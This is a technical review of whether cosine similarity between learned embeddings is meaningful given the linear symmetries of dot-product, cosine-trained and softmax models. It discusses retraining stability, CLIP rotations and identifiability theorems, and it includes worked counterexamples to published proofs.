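The first network classified handwritten digits. The second, a small convolutional network with 68 per cent accuracy, classified photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set. Both made the same predictions before and after the change, and their outputs differed only by rounding errors of about $10^{-5}$. The average absolute change in cosine was 0.133 for the digits and 0.050 for CIFAR-10. Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two sets share divided by the number in at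 least one of them. The index averaged 0.72 in both networks.

Cain interprets the result for digits as a change in about 28 per cent of the nearest neighbours, but this overstates it. If two lists of ten share s items, they contain 20 − s different items in total, so

$$J = \frac{s}{20 - s}, \qquad s = \frac{20J}{1 + J}.$$

For J = 0.72, s is about 8.4, so about 16 per cent of the neighbours changed. The index is lower than the shared fraction because each replacement removes an item from the intersection and adds one to the union. Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026), in *Link Prediction or Perdition*, point out that for sets of equal size each measure determines the other, and they prefer the shared fraction because it is easier to interpret. The conversion is exact for one pair of lists but approximate for an average. If stability varies between images, the true change is somewhat above 16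 per cent. It could reach 28 per cent only if every list either stayed the same or lost all ten neighbours.

The digits network had more than twice the change in cosine but the same neighbour overlap, so the average change in cosine is a poor guide to how many neighbours change.

Cain then varied the condition number c of the inserted map in the CIFAR-10 network. At c = 20, cosines changed by 0.08 on average, and 37 per cent of the images had a different nearest neighbour. The Jaccard index was 0.63, which corresponds to about 7.7 shared neighbours out of ten. Lin and Sinnamon's exact bound allows a cosine to change by up to 1.81 at c = 20. The average change was less than a twentieth of that, probably because an average pair of vectors is not lined up with the directions that the map stretches most and least.

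A condition number of 20 is plausible. In the digits network, the variance of the hidden vectors ranged from about 0.015 in the weakest direction to 36.6 in the strongest. Whitening, a common preprocessing step, makes these variances equal, so it stretches the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. It can therefore be a more extreme map than any that Cain describes in detail. The main limits of the experiments, which Cain acknowledges, are that they alter a single hidden layer and use small models.

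### What changes when training is repeated

Inserting a map shows how similarities could change without affecting the predictions, but the size of the change depends on which map the experimenter chooses. To find out how similarities change in practice, researchers train the same model several times and compare the results.

Méroué and colleagues did this for models of knowledge graphs, which are collections of facts such as (France, hasCapital, Paris). The models learn a vector for each entity and often one for each relation, and then predict missing facts. One of them, DistMult, scores a fact by multiplying the vectors of the first entity h, the relation r and the second entity t coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products:

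$$\sum_{l=1}^{k} h_l\, r_l\, t_l.$$

In DistMult, doubling one coordinate of every entity vector and dividing the same coordinate of every relation vector by four leaves all the scores unchanged. Each coordinate can therefore be rescaled separately, which is the diagonal part of the freedom that a dot-product model has.

Each model was trained five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. On FB15k-237, a data set with 14,541 entities, DistMult averaged 0.312 on the usual accuracy measure, with a standard deviation of only 0.002. Yet two runs shared an average of 5.6 of an entity's ten nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, and cosine gave similar results.

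| Model | Difference between versions | Individual predictions | Shared neighbours out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cain's digits network | inserted map | identical | 8.4 |
| Cain's CIFAR-10 network | inserted map | identical | 8.4 |
| Cain's CIFAR-10 network, c = 20 | inserted map | identical | 7.7 |
| DistMult on FB15k-237 | random seed | differ | 5.6 |

Retraining changed more neighbours than Cain's maps did, but the free choice of C does not explain all of this change, because the predictions changed too. For most of the models and data sets that Méroué and colleagues tested, two runs gave the same top answer to about 60 per cent of the questions or fewer. Two runs of RotatE, another model, shared on average only 4.3 of their ten best answers on FB15k-237. The accuracy measure does not reflect these disagreements because it depends only on where the correct answer appears in each list.

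Giving every run the same split before comparing neighbours, such as the even split $BB^T = (M^TM)^{1/2}$ in a dot-product model, could separate the effect of the scaling from that of the predictions. Any remaining disagreement would come from differences in the predicted scores.

Méroué and colleagues also found that changing just one source of randomness, whether the starting vectors, the order of the training data, the random false facts used in training or the dropout, caused about as much instability as changing all of them. Using the same seeds on five types of graphics processor had a comparable effect. Neighbour lists can therefore diverge even when the starting vectors are the same. Models with higher accuracy were not reliably more stable than middling ones. Combining several runs by voting made the predictions more stable, but voting does not provide a way to combine the runs'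 neighbourhoods.

In *The Impact of Dimensionality on the Stability of Node Embeddings*, Schumacher, Reichelt and Strohmaier (2026) tested whether separate runs end with the same geometry. They trained five methods that learn vectors for the nodes of a network, running each method 30 times on each real data set at each number of dimensions tested, from 4 to 4,096. One method, node2vec, takes random walks through a network and applies a word2vec-style objective to the resulting sequences of nodes. To compare two runs, Schumacher and colleagues rotated one set of vectors to match the other as closely as possible, then averaged the cosine between each node's two vectors.

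By this measure, node2vec was highly stable, and its runs often matched almost perfectly in larger dimensions. This supports the view that training tends to produce the same scaling each time. The evidence is weaker for the largest dimensions, because one of the data sets has only 2,708 nodes, and in 4,096 dimensions a rotation can perfectly match any set of 2,708 perpendicular unit vectors to any other such set. The runs also shared their training settings, which may explain part of the agreement.

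Even so, the neighbour lists changed between runs. For node2vec, the Jaccard index of the lists became relatively high as the number of dimensions grew, but it rarely came close to 1 for any of the five methods. Schumacher and colleagues also took a node's cosines with every neighbour on either list and compared them between the two runs. The cosines tended to be almost the same for every method except GraphSAGE. This suggests that the nodes that dropped off a list were often nearly as close as those that replaced them. The measure is lenient, though. It gives a similarity of 0.97 even if a node's cosines with two neighbours are 0.9 and 0.7 in one run and 0.7 and 0.9 in the other.

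The observation is about a decade old. Schumacher and colleagues credit Hellrich and Hahn with first drawing attention to it in word embeddings, where changing only the random seed substantially changed the nearest neighbours. Later studies found that words' neighbours became more stable with more dimensions, with stability often levelling off at around 300. Carrington and colleagues warn that training several times and keeping the run with the best score on a word test is a random search through solutions that are equally good under the training objective.

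### Frequent words in BERT

Word frequency affects both the stability of neighbours and the accuracy of cosines, two effects that are easy to confuse. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies of word2vec-style vectors, which found that the neighbours of rare words are unreliable. Zhou and colleagues themselves studied common words in BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence.

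Zhou and colleagues used pairs of sentences that contain the same word, with expert labels for whether it has the same meaning in both. They counted a cosine above 0.8 between the word's two vectors as a prediction of the same meaning. Among the most frequent tenth of the examples, the experts judged that 54 per cent had the same meaning, but by this rule they predicted the same meaning for only 25 per cent. High frequency was still associated with low cosine after they controlled for how many meanings each word has. They suspect this is because a frequent word's vectors are more spread out, and across 39,621 words they found a correlation of 0.62 between frequency and the size of the region that a word's vectors occupy.

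This is a bias relative to human judgement within one fixed model. It could occur even if the training objective determined every cosine uniquely, so removing the freedom to choose C would not necessarily correct it. A simple adjustment for frequency doesn't correct it either. When Zhou and colleagues added frequency to cosine in a linear prediction of human similarity ratings, the share of variation explained rose only from 44.3 to 44.6 per cent.

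## Does training on cosine similarity remove the ambiguity?

Steck and colleagues suggest training embeddings on cosine similarity instead of dot products, so that training and comparison use the same measure. Bouhsine argues for this more fully. He accepts their mathematics but blames the combination of a dot-product objective with a cosine measure. He argues that cosine is sound when training keeps the vectors at length 1.

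He states a general rule, the "alignment principle", for when a distance gives meaningful comparisons of learned vectors. As worded, the rule allows the objective to have symmetries that change the distance, which is the case it should exclude. His argument requires that every symmetry of the objective leave the distance unchanged. Cosine doesn't meet this requirement for matrix factorisation with a product penalty, but it would for a model whose only remaining symmetries were rotations.

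### Normalising after training

Software often divides vectors by their lengths before storing them in a search index. Doing this after training does not change their cosine similarities, because cosine similarity already divides by the lengths.

Normalisation does make Euclidean distance agree with cosine. For two vectors of length 1,

$$\|x-y\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(x,y),$$

so both measures give the same list of neighbours, as Bouhsine shows. But the list still depends on C. Steck and colleagues explain in matrix terms why normalising cannot undo a diagonal rescaling. The rescaling multiplies each column of B by its own factor, whereas normalisation multiplies each row, and in general no set of row factors cancels unequal column factors.

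*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* also suggests that normalising earlier can help. One can standardise each item's column of the data to mean zero and variance one, or correct for popularity during training, as word2vec does when it draws random contexts with probability proportional to their frequency to the power 3/4. These steps change the predictions and may well improve the similarities. But if the objective still depends on the vectors only through their dot products, the full GL(k) ambiguity remains.

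### Normalising inside the loss

Bouhsine instead makes unit length a condition of the optimisation:

$$\min_{A,B}\; L(AB^T) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|b_j\| = 1 \text{ for every item } j.$$

A program can enforce this by dividing each item vector by its length after every training step, or by computing the loss from $b_j/\|b_j\|$. With the second method, the stored vectors can have any length, but their lengths don't affect the predictions or the cosines.

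The constrained model cannot produce every set of scores that the original can. In the three-item example, $b_1 = 0.4\,b_2 + 0.2\,b_3$ holds in every version with k = 2. If items 2 and 3 have length 1, item 1 has length at most 0.6, so no two-dimensional model with unit-length items can produce those six scores. The constraint also rules out the scores for films P and Q in the first example, because Q's score is three times P's for every user. An unconstrained model can represent such a difference in overall appeal through vector length, but a unit-length model has to use direction or a separate bias.

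Normalisation also has to be the last step before the dot product. Steck and colleagues mention that layer normalisation may help with cosine training. It shifts and scales each vector so that its coordinates have mean zero and variance one, but the standard version then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. If the user and item networks both end this way, the diagonal rescaling is possible again, because multiplying the item factors by d and dividing the user factors by d, coordinate by coordinate, leaves every score unchanged.

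### A rescaling that keeps every length

Bouhsine's central proposition is that unit length on the items rules out every diagonal rescaling except the identity, provided that the item vectors make full use of the k dimensions. Four items are enough to refute it:

$$\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2},\quad \frac{(1,-1)}{\sqrt2},\quad \frac{(-1,1)}{\sqrt2},\quad \frac{(-1,-1)}{\sqrt2}.$$

Multiply the first coordinate of each by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$. The squared length of every item is then (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1, as before. Dividing the users' coordinates by the same factors keeps every score, and Bouhsine's constraint allows the users any length. Yet the cosine of the first two items goes from 0 to

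$$\frac{1.5 - 0.5}{2} = 0.5.$$

More generally, the factors $\sqrt{1+t}$ and $\sqrt{1-t}$ give these two items a cosine of t, for any t strictly between −1 and 1. In this model, the constraint does not narrow the range of values their cosine can take.

The mistake is in one step of the proof. Subtracting the length condition before the rescaling from the one after it gives, for each item j,

$$\sum_{l=1}^{k} (d_l^2 - 1)\,b_{jl}^2 = 0,$$

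where $d_l$ is the factor for coordinate l. Bouhsine concludes that every item must have a zero in each coordinate whose factor differs from 1. But the terms can have opposite signs and cancel. In the example they are 0.25 and −0.25.

### The condition that works

A correct condition also has to cover maps that aren't diagonal. Suppose the items are (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2. Apart from sign changes, the only diagonal rescaling that keeps both at length 1 is the identity, so Bouhsine's conclusion is true of them. But non-diagonal invertible maps can keep both at length 1 and give them any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

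Let C be any invertible map with metric matrix $G = C^TC$, and let $H = G - I$. An item that has length 1 both before and after the map satisfies $b_j^Tb_j = 1$ and $b_j^TGb_j = 1$, and therefore

$$b_j^T H\, b_j = 0.$$

This equation is linear in the entries of H, with the entries of $b_jb_j^T$ as coefficients. H is symmetric, so it has k(k + 1)/2 unknown entries. If the matrices $b_jb_j^T$ span all symmetric k-by-k matrices, meaning that every symmetric matrix is a weighted sum of them, the only solution is H = 0. Then $C^TC = I$, and C is a rotation.

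The condition is also necessary. If the matrices don't span, some non-zero H satisfies all the equations, and $I + \varepsilon H$ is positive-definite for small enough ε. Its square root is a map that keeps every item at length 1 but is not a rotation. This map changes at least one cosine, because H is non-zero and the items span the k dimensions, so $b_i^THb_j$ can't be zero for every pair of items.

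Spanning requires at least k(k + 1)/2 items, which is 3 for k = 2, 1,275 for k = 50 and 295,296 for k = 768. The simulation by Steck and colleagues has 1,000 items and k = 50, so a model of that size trained with unit-length items would still have at least 275 free numbers in G.

Having enough items doesn't guarantee that the matrices $b_jb_j^T$ span the space of symmetric matrices. If every coordinate of every item is $1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$, each of these matrices has $1/k$ in every diagonal entry, so no weighted sum of them can have unequal diagonal entries. For $k = 50$ there are about $10^{15}$ such vectors, and even a catalogue containing all of them would allow a diagonal rescaling. If the directions of the vectors vary irregularly, the matrices will normally span the space once there are enough items.

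A score table of rank k has a version with unit-length item vectors only if some positive-definite G satisfies $b_j^TGb_j = 1$ for every item j, where the $b_j$ are the item vectors from any version of the model. Once there are more items than entries in G, most tables have no such version. For a large catalogue, requiring unit-length items therefore makes the cosines unique but also restricts which scores the model can predict.

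Even when the condition holds exactly, a small change in the predictions may allow a large change in the cosines. Adding a fifth item to the four above, at 50 degrees to the horizontal axis, makes the matrices span, so only rotations remain. But the rescaling with t = 0.5 shortens the new item by 4.4 per cent. Restoring it to length 1 raises its scores by 4.6 per cent and leaves all other scores unchanged, while the cosine between the first two items still moves from 0 to 0.5. If an error of that size barely changes the loss, training may not reliably produce one version rather than the other.

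### Unit length on both sides

Cosine training in the full sense normalises the users as well, so that every score is a cosine. A map C then has to satisfy another equation for each user:

$$a_u^T G^{-1} a_u = 1.$$

These equations make the choice of G narrower. If the matrices $a_ua_u^T$ span all symmetric matrices, they are enough to force G = I without any help from the items, by the same argument as before. But they are linear in $G^{-1}$ and not in G, so adding them to the item equations can leave a separate second solution. The following two models have unit vectors throughout and identical scores:

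| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Items | (0.707, 0.707), (0.707, −0.707) | (0.866, 0.5), (0.866, −0.5) |
| Users | (0.866, 0.5), (0.866, −0.5) | (0.707, 0.707), (0.707, −0.707) |
| Each user's higher score | 0.966 | 0.966 |
| Each user's lower score | 0.259 | 0.259 |
| Cosine between the items | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cosine between the users | 0.5 | 0 |

The same rescaling by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and $\sqrt{0.5}$ turns the first model into the second. Only t = 0 and t = 0.5 keep all the lengths at 1. A third item at (1, 0) would rule out the second model, because the rescaling would stretch that item to length 1.22.

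Zhao and Li (2026) prove a general result in *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* for models in which networks compute the vectors. They assume that each network's outputs, before normalisation, fill some open region of the k-dimensional space. Under this assumption, rotations are the only ambiguity that remains after two-sided cosine training. A map C with its compensating change preserves the numerator of every cosine score, so it preserves the scores only if it stretches every vector that a network can produce by the same factor. Over an open region, only a rotation combined with a uniform scaling does this, and normalisation removes the scaling. Two such models with identical scores must therefore agree on every cosine between items.

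A finite catalogue with one free vector per item never fills an open region, so the theorem doesn't apply to ordinary matrix factorisation. The relevant condition there is the spanning condition. Zhao and Li also warn that normalising one side, as Bouhsine's constraint does, remedies unstable training but doesn't guarantee identifiability. They say the remaining freedom depends on the geometry of the trained vectors, and the spanning condition specifies which geometry is enough for identifiability.

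### Seven ways to constrain the vectors

Zhao and Li compared seven constraints on an artificial problem with a known answer. They built a target function of two inputs from a few known patterns of different strengths, then trained a pair of linear encoders to reproduce it, with four random seeds per constraint. The two alignment values, one for each encoder, measure how closely the individual coordinates match the true patterns, where 1 is a perfect match.

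| Constraint | Freedom that remains, according to Zhao and Li | Squared error | Alignment | Distance between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | GL(k) | 0.0004 | 0.605, 0.619 | 0.326 |
| Unit length, one side | nearly GL(k) | 0.0092 | 0.561, 0.420 | 0.284 |
| Unit variance per coordinate, one side | rotations and shears | 0.0004 | 0.607, 0.593 | 0.330 |
| Unit length, both sides | rotations | 0.0568 | 0.529, 0.550 | 0.212 |
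| No negative coordinates, both sides | reordering and positive rescaling of coordinates | 4.251 | 0.576, 0.446 | 0.280 |
| Whitening, as a penalty | close to reordering and signs | 0.0169 | 0.651, 0.549 | 0.348 |
| Whitening, enforced exactly | reordering and signs | 0.0004 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.000 |

They call cosine normalisation the weakest of the two-sided schemes because only exact whitening recovers the true patterns. This ranking applies to interpreting single coordinates. The order is different for comparing items by cosine, because a rotation lowers the alignment score without changing any item's neighbours. Forbidding negative coordinates leaves a smaller group of maps than cosine training does, but that group includes the positive diagonal rescalings, which change cosines.

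The last column is a better guide to similarity. Zhao and Li compute the distance between two runs after Procrustes matching, which usually means applying the rotation that brings one set of vectors closest to the other. If two cosine-trained runs differed only by a rotation, this distance would be zero. It is 0.212, lower than for every other scheme except exact whitening, but far from zero. This is probably because a cosine cannot exceed 1, so the normalised model could not fit the target well. Its error is about 140 times that of the unconstrained model, and different runs may have reached different approximations. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, which only covers runs with identical scores, but it gives the theorem little support.

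### Two CLIP models and one rotation

Most evidence about cosine training at scale comes from CLIP, OpenAI's two-tower model for images and captions, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. Both towers normalise their outputs. In each batch of N matching pairs, training raises the cosines of those pairs and lowers the cosines of the N² − N mismatched pairs. Bouhsine cites CLIP as a model in which the ambiguity never arises. That claim is probably right for models with identical scores, because the spanning condition is likely to hold with so many images and captions.

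Zhao and Li compared a standard CLIP model with two others, one with the same architecture but different training data and one with a different architecture. They used 64 images from each of 49 CIFAR-100 classes and reduced the vectors to the 32 directions in which they varied most. A simple classifier trained on one model's coordinates reached 0.28 accuracy on another's. After they fitted a single rotation between the two models, it reached 0.92. They take this to confirm that the models differ by the rotation that the theorem leaves undetermined.

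The theorem doesn't predict this on its own, because models trained separately make different predictions. The rotation's success is therefore a finding about training. The cosines could still differ, since a classifier can work despite considerable distortion and two models are most likely to agree in their 32 strongest directions. Comparing the rotation with the best general linear map would have tested the claim more directly. Zhao and Li also report correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 between the models' lists of singular values. The relative differences, 6.5 and 9.6 per cent, are more informative, because two lists sorted from largest to smallest usually correlate strongly.

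In a more demanding test, *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) fits a rotation between two independently trained models on images alone, then applies the same rotation to the text vectors. This also brings the two models' text vectors much closer together and improves zero-shot classification across models, in which a model labels images by comparing them with class names. A general map $C$ on the images would require $(C^{-1})^T$ on the texts, and the two are equal only when $C$ is a rotation. The successful transfer is therefore good evidence that the models are related by something close to a rotation, and that cosine training gives similar image cosines from one run to the next.

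### Do unique image cosines mean anything?

CLIP's loss compares images with captions and never compares two images. Mistretta, Baldrati and colleagues (2025), in *Cross the Gap*, argue that its image-image and text-text cosines are therefore unreliable, a problem they call intra-modal misalignment. Suppose two captions each have a cosine of 0.8 with the same image. Their cosine with each other can then be anything from 0.28 to 1. (Mistretta and colleagues give a narrower range, because they double the cosine distance, whereas it is the angle that can double.)

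Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, reply that this freedom disappears when an image has fixed cosines with many captions. The image's cosines with k caption vectors give k linear equations, which determine its vector. They say that any k distinct captions are enough, but the caption vectors must also be linearly independent. They acknowledge that training moves the caption vectors too, and offer a separate derivation for that case. With enough captions or images in general position, the table of image-caption cosines does determine every image-image cosine, which supports their conclusion.

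So the geometric argument doesn't show that CLIP's image cosines are arbitrary, but they could still be a poor measure of whether two images are alike. Mistretta and colleagues tested this by converting each query image into a text vector. They searched for an artificial word such that the caption "a photo of" followed by that word had the highest possible cosine with the image, then used the caption's vector to search for similar images. They measured the results by mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when images of the right class come earlier. Over 15 data sets, mAP rose from 39.2 to 41.2 for a small CLIP model, from 52.0 to 55.3 for a larger one, and from 55.5 to 58.3 for SigLIP, a similar model that judges each image-caption pair separately.

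Two controls strengthen their case. Using the same converted vectors lowered the small CLIP model's zero-shot classification accuracy from 61.9 to 56.4 per cent, so the conversion doesn't improve vectors in general. The conversion also barely changed SLIP's mAP, which went from 35.1 to 35.3. SLIP adds a term to CLIP's loss that compares altered copies of the same image.

Herzog and Wang think that the conversion helps for another reason: it squeezes an image into a single word, which usually names the main object, and the test labels name that object as well. They tried a simpler way to get the same effect. They took the captions "a photo of x" for the class names of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, found the directions in which these captions vary most, and kept half as many directions as the vectors have coordinates. They then compared images by cosine within that subspace.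 Their mAP scores, averaged over 13 data sets, are:

| Model | Does training compare images with images? | Original cosine | Query converted to text | Projected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | no | 41.6 | 42.9 | 49.0 |
| CLIP, large | no | 53.7 | 57.0 | 61.3 |
| SigLIP | no | 57.2 | 60.0 | 62.8 |
| SLIP | yes | 35.6 | 35.7 | 39.4 |
| SigLIP2 | yes | 58.6 | not tested | 64.4 |

The projection does not convert images into text, yet it outperforms that conversion on every model tested with both methods. It also improves SigLIP2, whose training includes an image-only objective, by 5.8 points, about as much as it improves SigLIP (5.6). The lack of an image-image loss therefore cannot explain most of the gain.

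They also repeated Mistretta and colleagues' experiment with photographs of cats and dogs. CLIP scored 99.3 with text queries but only 87.1 with image queries. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without text, scored 81.8 and 84.3 with image queries. A photograph of a cat on a sofa resembles photographs of other cats, but it also resembles one of a dog on a sofa, and an image query doesn't specify which resemblance counts.

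Their explanation fits most of the results, but it doesn't obviously account for SLIP. If conversion to a single word helps because it isolates the main object, it should help SLIP too, as the projection does. SLIP is much weaker on some of these tests, scoring 4.9 on car models against 24.9 for the small CLIP model, so perhaps its text encoder is too poor for the conversion to work. Herzog and Wang accept that their experiments do not strictly rule out misalignment.

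Their comparison of classifiers is also less one-sided than they suggest. With 16 labelled images per class, SigLIP classified new images by cosine more accurately than DINOv2 (82.5 against 78.2 per cent). With one labelled image per class, which is closest to directly comparing two images, DINOv2 scored 59.6 per cent, SigLIP 57.3 and CLIP 43.4. The models were trained on different data, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the loss.

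Whichever explanation is right, projecting the images amounts to choosing a new matrix G after training, one that gives zero weight to half of the directions. For the small CLIP model, this choice adds 7.4 points, even though cosine training had already made the original cosines unique up to the usual conditions. The best G depends on the task, as it did for word vectors. When Herzog and Wang searched a set of driving photographs, the projection lowered the larger CLIP model's mAP by 2.3 points for finding images with the same weather and by 1.0 for finding images from the same time of day, because it discards background information that those labels depend on.

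## Does the problem carry over to softmax models and deep networks?

Steck and colleagues derived their results for linear models, but they expect cosine similarity to have "similar problems, if not larger ones" in deep models, because these usually combine several regularisation methods and may regularise each layer differently. Each layer would then get its own scaling of the coordinates, which nobody chose. They offer no proof or experiment to support this conjecture.

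Whether the problem carries over depends on which layer the vectors come from. For the last layer of a softmax model, there is an exact theorem. For hidden layers, the answer depends on the type of unit and how the layers connect.

### The last layer of a softmax model

Most classifiers and language models end with a dot product. A network converts an input x, such as the text so far, into a vector $a_x$ of length k. Every possible output y, such as the next token (a word or piece of a word), has a vector $b_y$ of the same length. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

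$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(a_x\cdot b_y)}{\sum_{z}\exp(a_x\cdot b_z)}.$$

Inputs take the place of users, and outputs take the place of items. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) shows that GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers have this form. It also proves that if two such models give the same probabilities and their vectors are varied enough, an invertible linear map turns one model's input vectors into the other's.

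The proof takes three steps. The denominator is the same for every output, so it cancels when one divides the probability of y by the probability of z. If the models agree on this ratio, taking logarithms gives

$$(b'_y-b'_z)\cdot a'_x = (b_y-b_z)\cdot a_x.$$

Now choose k pairs of outputs whose differences are linearly independent, and put the differences into the rows of square matrices D and D′. The k equations become $D'a'_x = Da_x$, with the same two matrices for every input. Since D′ has an inverse,

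$$a'_x = D'^{-1}D\,a_x.$$

If we write this map as $(C^{-1})^T$ and substitute it into the first equation, we get $b'_y-b'_z = C(b_y-b_z)$, provided that the input vectors span all k dimensions. Together, the two maps give the same symmetry as in a dot-product model, so a softmax model has at least as much freedom as a dot-product model, with no additional freedom in its input vectors.

The requirement that the vectors be varied enough is called the diversity condition. The input vectors must span all k dimensions, and so must the differences between output vectors, which takes at least k + 1 outputs. GPT-2 should satisfy the condition easily, because it has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of coordinates in its vectors.

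An image classifier with ten classes and 512 coordinates can't satisfy the theorem's condition, because the differences between ten vectors span at most nine dimensions. The other 503 or more dimensions of the input vectors have no effect on the probabilities. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extend the theorem to such cases. They project the vectors onto the directions that affect the probabilities and prove that an invertible linear map relates the two models' projections, even if the models use different numbers of coordinates. The theorem doesn't constrain the rest of each vector, so adding the same large vector in an unused direction to every input vector would bring all the cosines close to 1 without changing any prediction.

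### A shift of all the output vectors

The theorem fixes only the differences between output vectors, which leaves one more freedom. Adding the same vector v to every output vector multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $\exp(a_x\cdot v)$, so the probabilities stay the same. Altogether, the output vectors can change by

$$b_y \to Cb_y + v.$$

Roeder and colleagues claim in their appendix that the output vectors themselves differ only by a linear map. But their equations also allow an added constant, which they lose when they delete a column of a matrix in the proof. Marconato and colleagues correctly state the result for differences between output vectors.

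The shift preserves the Euclidean distance between any two outputs but can change their cosine greatly. Take the three items from the earlier example, (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3), as output vectors. Subtracting 1 from each first coordinate gives (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 3). An input with vector (1, 0) still gives the outputs probabilities of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. But item 1's nearest neighbour by cosine changes from item 2 to item 3, whose cosine with item 1 is now exactly 1. Adding (10, 10) to the original vectors instead raises all three cosines above 0.99.

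Some relations between embeddings hold under every C but not under the shift. The scores of a dot-product model determine whether two items have a cosine of 1, but softmax probabilities do not. The relation $b_1 = 0.4b_2 + 0.2b_3$ also fails after the shift, because its weights add up to 0.6 and a linear relation is preserved only if they add up to 1. If two pairs of embeddings have equal differences, those differences stay equal after the shift.

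Models with biases have this freedom even without a softmax. In GloVe, adding v to every word vector and subtracting $a_c\cdot v$ from the bias of each context c changes no prediction. In a softmax model with a learned bias for each output, adding a common vector to every input vector also leaves the predictions unchanged if the biases are adjusted to compensate.

Training can determine the shift for reasons unrelated to meaning. When the output vectors are separate parameters, the gradients of the softmax loss sum to zero across the outputs, so plain gradient descent never changes the average output vector. A squared penalty on the output vectors pulls this average to zero, because that shift minimizes their total squared length. With Adam, the average can drift because each parameter has its own step size.

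### How closely do trained models follow the theorem?

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. They first reduced each model's vectors to between 16 and 768 of their strongest directions. They then used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors correlate as strongly as possible. The average of the resulting correlations is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the sets. The last-layer vectors were much more strongly correlated between models than the vectors from three earlier layers.

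This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer. It also goes beyond the theorem, since the four models differ in size and don't make identical predictions. But invertible linear maps don't change CCA scores, so two models could score perfectly and still have very different cosine similarities.

In the image experiment, the correlation between separately trained models rose with the amount of data and with network width, which ranged from 64 to 8,192 units. Larger models may therefore come closer to the linear relation, but this alone would not make their cosine similarities agree.

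### When the predictions are only nearly equal

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, so the theorem is useful in practice only if nearly equal predictions imply a nearly linear relation between the models' embeddings. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that making nearly equal predictions does not guarantee such a relation. They measure the gap between two models with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra log loss from predicting with one model when the outcomes follow the other.

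In the counterexample, every label has an output vector of length ρ in its own direction, and each input's vector is closest to that of its most likely label. A second model shuffles the output vectors among the labels and moves each input's vector along with its label. Both models give the highest probability to the same label for every input, but they rank the other labels differently. As ρ grows, the top label takes nearly all the probability, so these differences involve ever smaller probabilities and the KL divergence between the models falls towards zero. The input vectors don't change as ρ grows, and for a suitable shuffle, no linear map turns one model's input vectors into the other's.

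In a simulation of this construction, raising ρ from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. The shuffle also gives labels new neighbours. This is a more serious failure than the one in dot-product models, because no choice of C can repair it.

If each input in the data has a single correct label, two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible training loss and still have unrelated vectors. In text, many contexts allow several plausible next tokens, so models near the lowest loss must agree on the relative probabilities of those tokens. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few tokens are plausible, and the rest of the vocabulary has negligible probability.

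A similar rearrangement occurs in trained networks. Two image classifiers with two-dimensional vectors, trained on CIFAR-10, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18. One placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses, and the mean canonical correlation between the models was only 0.55. Their predictions were also quite different despite the similar losses, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. With only two dimensions, the ten classes have to share one circle, where each has only two neighbours. The experiment shows that equal performance doesn't imply equal geometry, but it isn't an example of the theorem.

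### Measures that do control the vectors

The 2025 paper also proposes a distance between models that counts differences on unlikely labels. It scales the two models' log-probabilities by how much they vary, then measures how much the difference between the models varies across inputs and across labels, and takes the worst case. If this distance is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the models' vectors, which runs from 0 to 1, is at most 2kε. The bound is therefore informative only for ε below 1/(2k), which is 0.25 for k = 2 but about 0.00065 for k = 768. The proof also requires several matrices built from nearly all the labels to be invertible.

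The bound held in all the synthetic tests, but the CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for it to be informative. On an artificial task with two-dimensional inputs, networks 256 units wide had predictions and vectors more similar to each other's than networks 16 units wide did.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler measure. Logits are the scores that enter the softmax. They remove the shift by centring the output vectors so that they add up to zero, and define

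$$d^2 = \text{average over inputs of } \|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2,$$

where u(x) and u′(x) are the two models' lists of logits for input x. They prove that

$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{d^2}{k\,\mu_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the k-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the logits, and must be positive. It measures how much the logits vary in the weakest of the k directions that the model uses. A model with one very weak direction therefore gets a poor guarantee. They prove a similar bound for a dissimilarity that is zero exactly when the two models' vectors are related as in the theorem. That bound assumes that any k differences from a common output vector are linearly independent.

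A small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if no probability is tiny. If every probability in both models is at least τ, with τ below 1/3, then

$$d^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 would guarantee only that $d^2$ is below about 23,000. A better proof could improve the dependence on τ by at most logarithmic factors, which would not make this bound useful.

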